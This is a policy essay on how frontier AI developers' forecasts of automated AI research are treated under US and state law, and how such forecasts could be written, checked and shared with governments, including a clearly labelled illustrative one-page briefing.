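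Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law also defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, so a developer that learned to train more efficiently could have a leading model that the ban doesn't cover.

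The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same ban and exception, but raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and bars private lawsuits. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The legislature lists the act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

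A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. They reasoned that saying nothing in interviews and blog posts is safer than saying something an attorney general might later call misleading, especially if it goes against prevailing opinion. The incentive is real but probably weak, given the small penalty and the exception. Large developers also can't stay completely silent, because SB 53 requires them to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. But most forecasts have appeared in testimony and essays, which are voluntary.

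SB 53 also gives some employees a way to object. Large developers have to provide an anonymous internal channel for staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and can't punish those staff for reporting a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. A researcher could use these protections to report that the company had misstated its biological risk, but probably not to report that the policy team had changed its forecast date for powerful AI to help win a subsidy, unless the change also misrepresented a catastrophic risk.

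#### Lying to Congress or an agency

Under section 1001 of the US federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to the federal government can go to prison for up to five years. The speaker does not have to be under oath, so the offence could cover a written submission to the White House. In Congress, the section covers only administrative matters and investigations or reviews that a committee has authorized, so it may not apply to every general policy hearing. A witness under oath commits perjury if she wilfully states something material that she "does not believe to be true".

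Neither offence covers an honest forecast, however wrong, though both could in principle cover a dishonest one. If an executive privately believed that automated AI research had a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 but swore to senators that she thought it was 60%, her false statement would be about her own belief, which would be very hard to prove. Even if she had read a memo in which the company's research staff put the chance at 10%, she could reply that she disagreed with them.

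Vague words protect the speaker even more. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer truthfully answered that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months, but didn't mention that he had had one himself. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true and it was the lawyer's job to press him. An executive who says that powerful AI "could" arrive by 2027 is in an even stronger position, because the word commits her to so little.

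The offences may harm record-keeping more than testimony. An official would need dated internal forecasts to check whether a company tells governments what its researchers think. A prosecutor would need them too, so a cautious company lawyer might advise researchers not to write them.

#### Consumer protection

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in October, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, none of which are specifically about forecasts.

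The FTC could still act against some forecasts, because it does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. A claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers can be unlawful if it would affect what they buy, and the FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims. If a developer sold a business a five-year subscription by promising that its system would replace the accounts department within a year, it might not be a defence that the developer believed the promise. Forecasts in testimony or policy submissions are much further from a sale, and American courts give companies wide protection when they lobby the government, because the constitution protects the right to petition it. It is too early to know whether the investigation will make developers more guarded in what they tell officials.

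#### Forecasts that investors hear

US companies often open investor presentations by warning that they contain "forward-looking statements". They do this because the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a forecast from private lawsuits if the company labels it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. The law also protects a forecast if the investor who sues can't prove that the speaker knew it was false.

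This safe harbour does not cover an initial public offering. Anthropic's shares had no public market when it filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, so the safe harbour did not protect the forecasts in that document. Investors who sue over a false statement of fact in a registration statement don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects its business to depend on AI improving AI, so a forecast of when that will happen would surely matter to investors.

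A company is not liable just because its forecast was wrong. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 175, which covers initial public offerings, protects certain statements, such as revenue projections and management's plans, if the company made them in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over forecasts that came with specific warnings.

The Supreme Court ruled on statements of opinion in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The government later sued over some of them. The court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become a false statement of fact because it proves mistaken. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out something important about its basis. One of the court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct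 is lawful without having asked a lawyer.

The same reasoning would apply if an AI developer's prospectus said "we believe that AI will probably automate our research by the end of 2028". If the company's researchers had looked into the question and mostly agreed, investors would have no case when the forecast turned out wrong. If an executive had made up the date, or most of the researchers had told her they expected it in 2035, investors could argue that the sentence implied a basis it didn't have. *Omnicare* is therefore close to what a government might want from a forecaster, since it tolerates error but penalizes hiding a lack of evidence. But it protects investors, so an energy ministry that built power stations because of the same sentence could not use it.

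Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its new forecasts can qualify for the safe harbour. But investors also read congressional testimony and can sue over knowingly or recklessly misleading statements in it. Company lawyers will therefore want to review what executives tell a committee, and they are more likely to add a standard warning than a probability. A warning such as "actual results may differ materially" applies equally to a 5% chance and a 95% chance. Executives can resist this pressure. In October, while Anthropic's share sale was still pending, Clark told the IMF that the early stages of the singularity had begun.

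Securities law makes companies quick to correct some numbers. In November 2026, Anthropic circulated details of a plan to sell 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each, then told bankers that the pricing information was inaccurate and that revised figures would follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow* (2026). No comparable rule would require the company to tell the White House if it stopped expecting powerful AI by early 2027.

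## What should a developer's forecast to a government contain?

A developer can tell a government more than the law requires. A forecast that officials could interpret, compare with others and check later would contain twelve elements, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Element | Reason to include it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A defined event with resolution criteria | Forecasters use one name for different events | Strong: in one survey, two definitions gave medians of 2047 and 2116 |
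| Probabilities for several dates | One date hides how widely the forecaster's belief is spread | Fairly strong: most people neglect time windows |
| A number or range, with the matching word | Readers attach very different numbers to the same word | Strong for understanding, thin for officials' decisions |
| Analytic confidence, in its own sentence | It shows whether waiting for more evidence is worthwhile | Moderate: sound theory, but US agencies disagreed about what the levels mean |
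| Public and non-public evidence, listed separately | Officials can check the public part and treat only the rest as news | Moderate: it follows from probability theory, without trials |
| Assumptions and conditions | Policy can change the outcome | Sound logic, but untested |
| Disagreement inside the company | An agreed text can hide estimates from 20% to 80% | Weak: a few well-documented cases |
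| Outside estimates of the same event | People discount biased advice better beside unbiased advice | Moderate: a laboratory experiment |
| Indicators and a date for the next update | Officials know when to reconsider | Weak: common in intelligence work, but untested |
| The forecaster's interests | Outsiders can't see some conflicts | Mixed: disclosure sometimes makes advice worse |
| Past forecasts and their outcomes | Only a record can show calibration | Strong in principle, but no developer has a long record |
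| Any policy request, in a separate document | The request might otherwise shape the forecast | Indirect: reforms at investment banks |

A developer with room for only a few of these items should keep the event, the dates, the number and the evidence, because an official can't get them anywhere else. The declaration of interests can be a single line next to the outside estimate.

Developers will probably find non-public evidence the hardest to present. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought a staff survey in the report was little evidence of the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also objected that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence that it only summarized.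 An official who receives such a summary can't tell whether the evidence is strong. The developer can help by stating what its probability would be without the non-public evidence, and by naming someone outside the company who has seen that evidence.

A staff survey is more useful for showing disagreement. The developer should collect each researcher's estimate before they discuss the question, then report the range of the middle half of the answers and the main reason the doubters give.

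### The 60% forecast on one page

The following invented briefing rewrites Clark's forecast as an official might receive it in December 2026. Neither Clark nor Anthropic wrote it. Figures and details with no real source are marked "illustrative."

> **AI systems that develop their own successors**
>
> There is about a 60% chance (likely) that by 31 December 2028 a frontier AI model will be able to train its successor without human involvement. The chance is about 30% by the end of 2027 and 70% (illustrative) by the end of 2030. Jack Clark made this estimate in May 2026 and has not revised it (illustrative).
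>
> *Event.* The forecast comes true if a frontier model trains a successor that beats it on at least 15 of 20 tests chosen in advance, and outside evaluators confirm from the logs that nobody wrote code, chose experiments or repaired the run. People may set the budget and stop the run. (All criteria are illustrative.)
>
> *Confidence.* We have low confidence in this estimate (illustrative). There is strong evidence that AI can do the engineering but little evidence that it can supply new research ideas.
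>
> *Evidence.* The evidence is mainly public. The best score on a test of fixing real software rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. AI systems score 25–28% at improving small models, and human experts score 51%. Based on public evidence alone, the estimate would be 55% (illustrative).
>
> *Conditions.* The estimate assumes that AI systems keep improving as developers scale them up. It allows for a 10% chance that governments restrict AI research. The chance of the event is 25% with restrictions and 64% without them. (All three figures are illustrative.)
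>
> *Other views.* Half of the 50 researchers we asked gave between 40% and 75% (illustrative). Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, told senators "about 50%" for a similar event by the same date.
>
> *Indicator.* Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. This estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the share for June 2027 is above 60%, we expect to raise our forecast to about 75%. If it is below 35%, we expect to lower it to about 40%. We will report either way by 1 August 2027. (Thresholds, revisions and dates are illustrative.)
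>
> *Interests and record.* Clark co-founded Anthropic, which gains if investors expect rapid progress. In March 2025 the company wrote that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It gave no probability, and the outcome is still open.
>
> This page contains no policy request.

Whoever drafts such a page has to ask Clark whether he means "60%+" or "~60%", because only one can appear on the page. His estimate is also seven months old and may have changed.

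"Likely" applies only to the 60%. The researchers' range of 40% to 75% includes values that ODNI would call "unlikely", "roughly even chance" and "likely", so no single term fits it.

The invented figures have to agree with the real ones. Clark thinks that a miss in 2028 would reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods, so the page adds only ten percentage points for the two years after that. The weighted average of the conditional figures has to match the headline: 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 64% is about 60%. The planned revisions have to balance too. If one result would raise the estimate by 15 points and another would lower it by 20, the forecaster should think the rise is about a third more likely than the fall, say 40% against 30%. If she thinks the rise is much more likely than that, her estimate is already too low.

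The forecast is about what a model will be able to do, but the resolution criteria don't cover the case where a company could run the test and chooses not to. This might happen especially if governments ask the industry to slow down. The criteria could let the evaluators judge from a smaller run, but the evaluators would then have to guess whether the result holds at full scale.

Independent outside estimates are hard to find. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Sam Altman's expectation of an automated AI researcher by 2028, but he runs a rival company with much the same incentives. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, but Clark co-wrote that paper, so it isn't a second opinion on his forecast.

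### The 26% indicator

Anthropic published the 26% figure in September 2026, along with measures of how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company used a scale from the research non-profit Epoch AI and plans to publish the figures regularly. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work and led 26% of it, but did not work fully autonomously on any part. The share was therefore zero by Clark's definition, which excludes human involvement. It could remain zero even if Claude led 90% of the work, because people could still be involved in all of it.

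The ratings are a weakness because Anthropic's models rated the work of Anthropic's models. If next year's ratings come from a newer model that tends to rate higher, the share could rise without any change in the work. Anthropic could use the same model for the ratings each time and let outsiders check a sample. An evaluator who re-rated 200 randomly chosen pieces of work would estimate the share to within about six percentage points, which is enough to tell 26% from 15%.

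A share of work also doesn't measure speed. Claude might lead many easy tasks while progress still depends on a few hard ones that people do. METR estimated the pace of progress separately, after its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The pace estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

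An official should ask for both the share of research work done by AI and the pace of research progress. If both rise, automated research is probably getting closer. If only the share rises, AI may be taking over work that wasn't limiting progress.

Extrapolating the share alone gives an early date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that on this trend Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and that the research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Clark gave full automation only a 30% chance by then. The extrapolation rests on less than a year of data, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest. An agreement among companies to slow down would change what the indicator means, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier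 labs* warns that its figures would then probably change.

### Should developers supply data and leave the forecasting to others?

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 ask for measurements instead of predictions. In the White House consultation where Anthropic gave its date for powerful AI, METR asked the government to measure how far the leading American developers had automated their research. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for whistleblower protection and mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks.

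Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, make the most detailed request. They want policymakers to consider requiring companies to send standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports would cover how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, what fraction of research contributions comes from AI, and how they oversee the AI systems that do the work. They say existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure.

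There is a good case for giving governments only data, without a forecast. A developer has a stake in its forecast and little special knowledge of 2030, whereas outsiders can check its measurements. A government with the same data could hire forecasters who have no stake in the answer.

But the data are hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. A ministry's analysts would have less access and less time than METR's researchers did. The developer also knows things that no standard form requests, such as which experiments have just failed. Its own predictions are useful evidence too. According to Mowshowitz, the material Anthropic showed METR included forecasts of a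 future model's results.

A company can also mislead through its choice of data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. OpenAI had published its own a month earlier. Developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage, but it doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. An official who had only the loss curves would miss much of what matters for automated research.

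Developers should forecast their own next results, such as the share of research Claude will lead in six months, which would also build a record that officials can score. For events several years away, the government should get outside estimates and treat the developer's forecast as one among several. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that companies build models of their own research automation in a form they can share, and that governments combine several statistical models with the judgment of human analysts.

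### Protecting trade secrets

A company that explains exactly why it expects a breakthrough may show its rivals how to achieve it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Most of the one-page briefing would be of no use to a rival, because dates, probabilities, conditions and past forecasts don't reveal a training method. The non-public evidence is riskier to share, but developers can restrict who sees it. METR suggested in June 2025 that developers could share sensitive information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments develop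 systems for confidential reports, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Totals protect companies poorly when few report. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

The METR assessment also shows how to publish conclusions when the evidence has to stay secret. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether a finding depended significantly on it. A public version of a forecast could follow the same rule. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should go further and subpoena the evidence.

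Secrets can still leak from whoever receives them. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A government body can also be hacked, so it should ask to inspect the most sensitive evidence at the company instead of taking copies.

A duty to disclose could also discourage companies from looking for bad news, as METR acknowledged in its 2025 proposal. A company that had to hand over every internal forecast might stop making them. Governments can reduce this problem by asking first for figures that a company needs anyway, such as how it allocates computing power. Anthropic says computing power is also among the easiest inputs to verify (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

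### Who should see it first?

A private briefing lets officials see confidential evidence and ask follow-up questions, but it usually leaves no text that anyone can score later. A written submission fixes the wording but doesn't let officials ask follow-up questions. An open hearing puts the forecast on the public record, but a witness has only a few minutes, and legislators may ask about other subjects. The developer should therefore write the submission first, let technical experts question it in private, and use the same wording at a hearing.

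Anthropic seems to have understood the value of speaking early. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, a June 2026 Axios story, Clark said the company wanted lawmakers informed before they started hearing about self-improving AI in earnest. A dated written forecast would have given those conversations a fixed reference.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute both employ people who test frontier models, so either could question the estimate first. An American developer briefing the US government should probably start with the Center, because it serves the officials who will use the forecast. US freedom-of-information law also exempts from disclosure confidential commercial information that a company gives to a federal agency, whereas a congressional committee can publish what it receives.

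The centre answers to an administration whose president has called the warnings about AI a conspiracy, so its staff may find it awkward to endorse an early date. The British institute doesn't have that problem, but American legislators may pay less attention to its view. Sending both the same page would take little effort, and any difference between their conclusions would be informative. Either could ask what result since May would have lowered Clark's estimate, and whether anyone had looked for it.

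#### When a legislator wants one number

A witness without a number ready may answer more firmly than her written text warrants, as Clark did in 2025. She should choose a number before the hearing, because people tend to be overconfident when they have to produce a probability on the spot. A good answer to a question about automated AI research would be: "About 60% by the end of 2028, and about 30% by the end of 2027. That's my own judgment, mostly from public evidence."

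The answer takes about ten seconds, even with two numbers and a time window. If the legislator insists on one number, the witness should give the 60% with its date. If he asks whether the event will happen, she can say it is more likely than not, but she expects to be wrong four times in ten. If he asks about a different event, such as mass unemployment, she should say that the 60% doesn't apply to it. A witness without an estimate can promise one in writing within a week instead of inventing one.

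#### When staff shorten the text

Congressional aides and civil servants will cut a page to a paragraph and then to a line. A caveat in a separate sentence is easily lost, and a general warning such as "this is highly uncertain" is of little use even if it survives. The developer should write the short versions itself and put the most important caveat in the same sentence as the number. A one-line version might read: "About 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by the end of 2027, because AI can already do most of the engineering but may not be able to do the research."

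Someone can still cut that sentence off after "2028". The developer can ask to see the office's summary before it circulates, and can publish the full page so that readers of the summary can look up the rest. There isn't much evidence that either step works, but both are easy.

#### Will officials read a page?

A minister may read only the opening lines, so the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence tells analysts to put the main message first. The first two sentences of the briefing give the event, three dates and a probability for each, so a minister who stops there has the most useful part.

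The rest of the page is for her advisers. An energy ministry's analyst needs the forecast's conditions to plan for different levels of demand, a budget official needs the date of the next update, and a technical institute needs the criteria and the evidence. Even if none of them reads it, officials will still have a dated forecast to score when 2028 ends.
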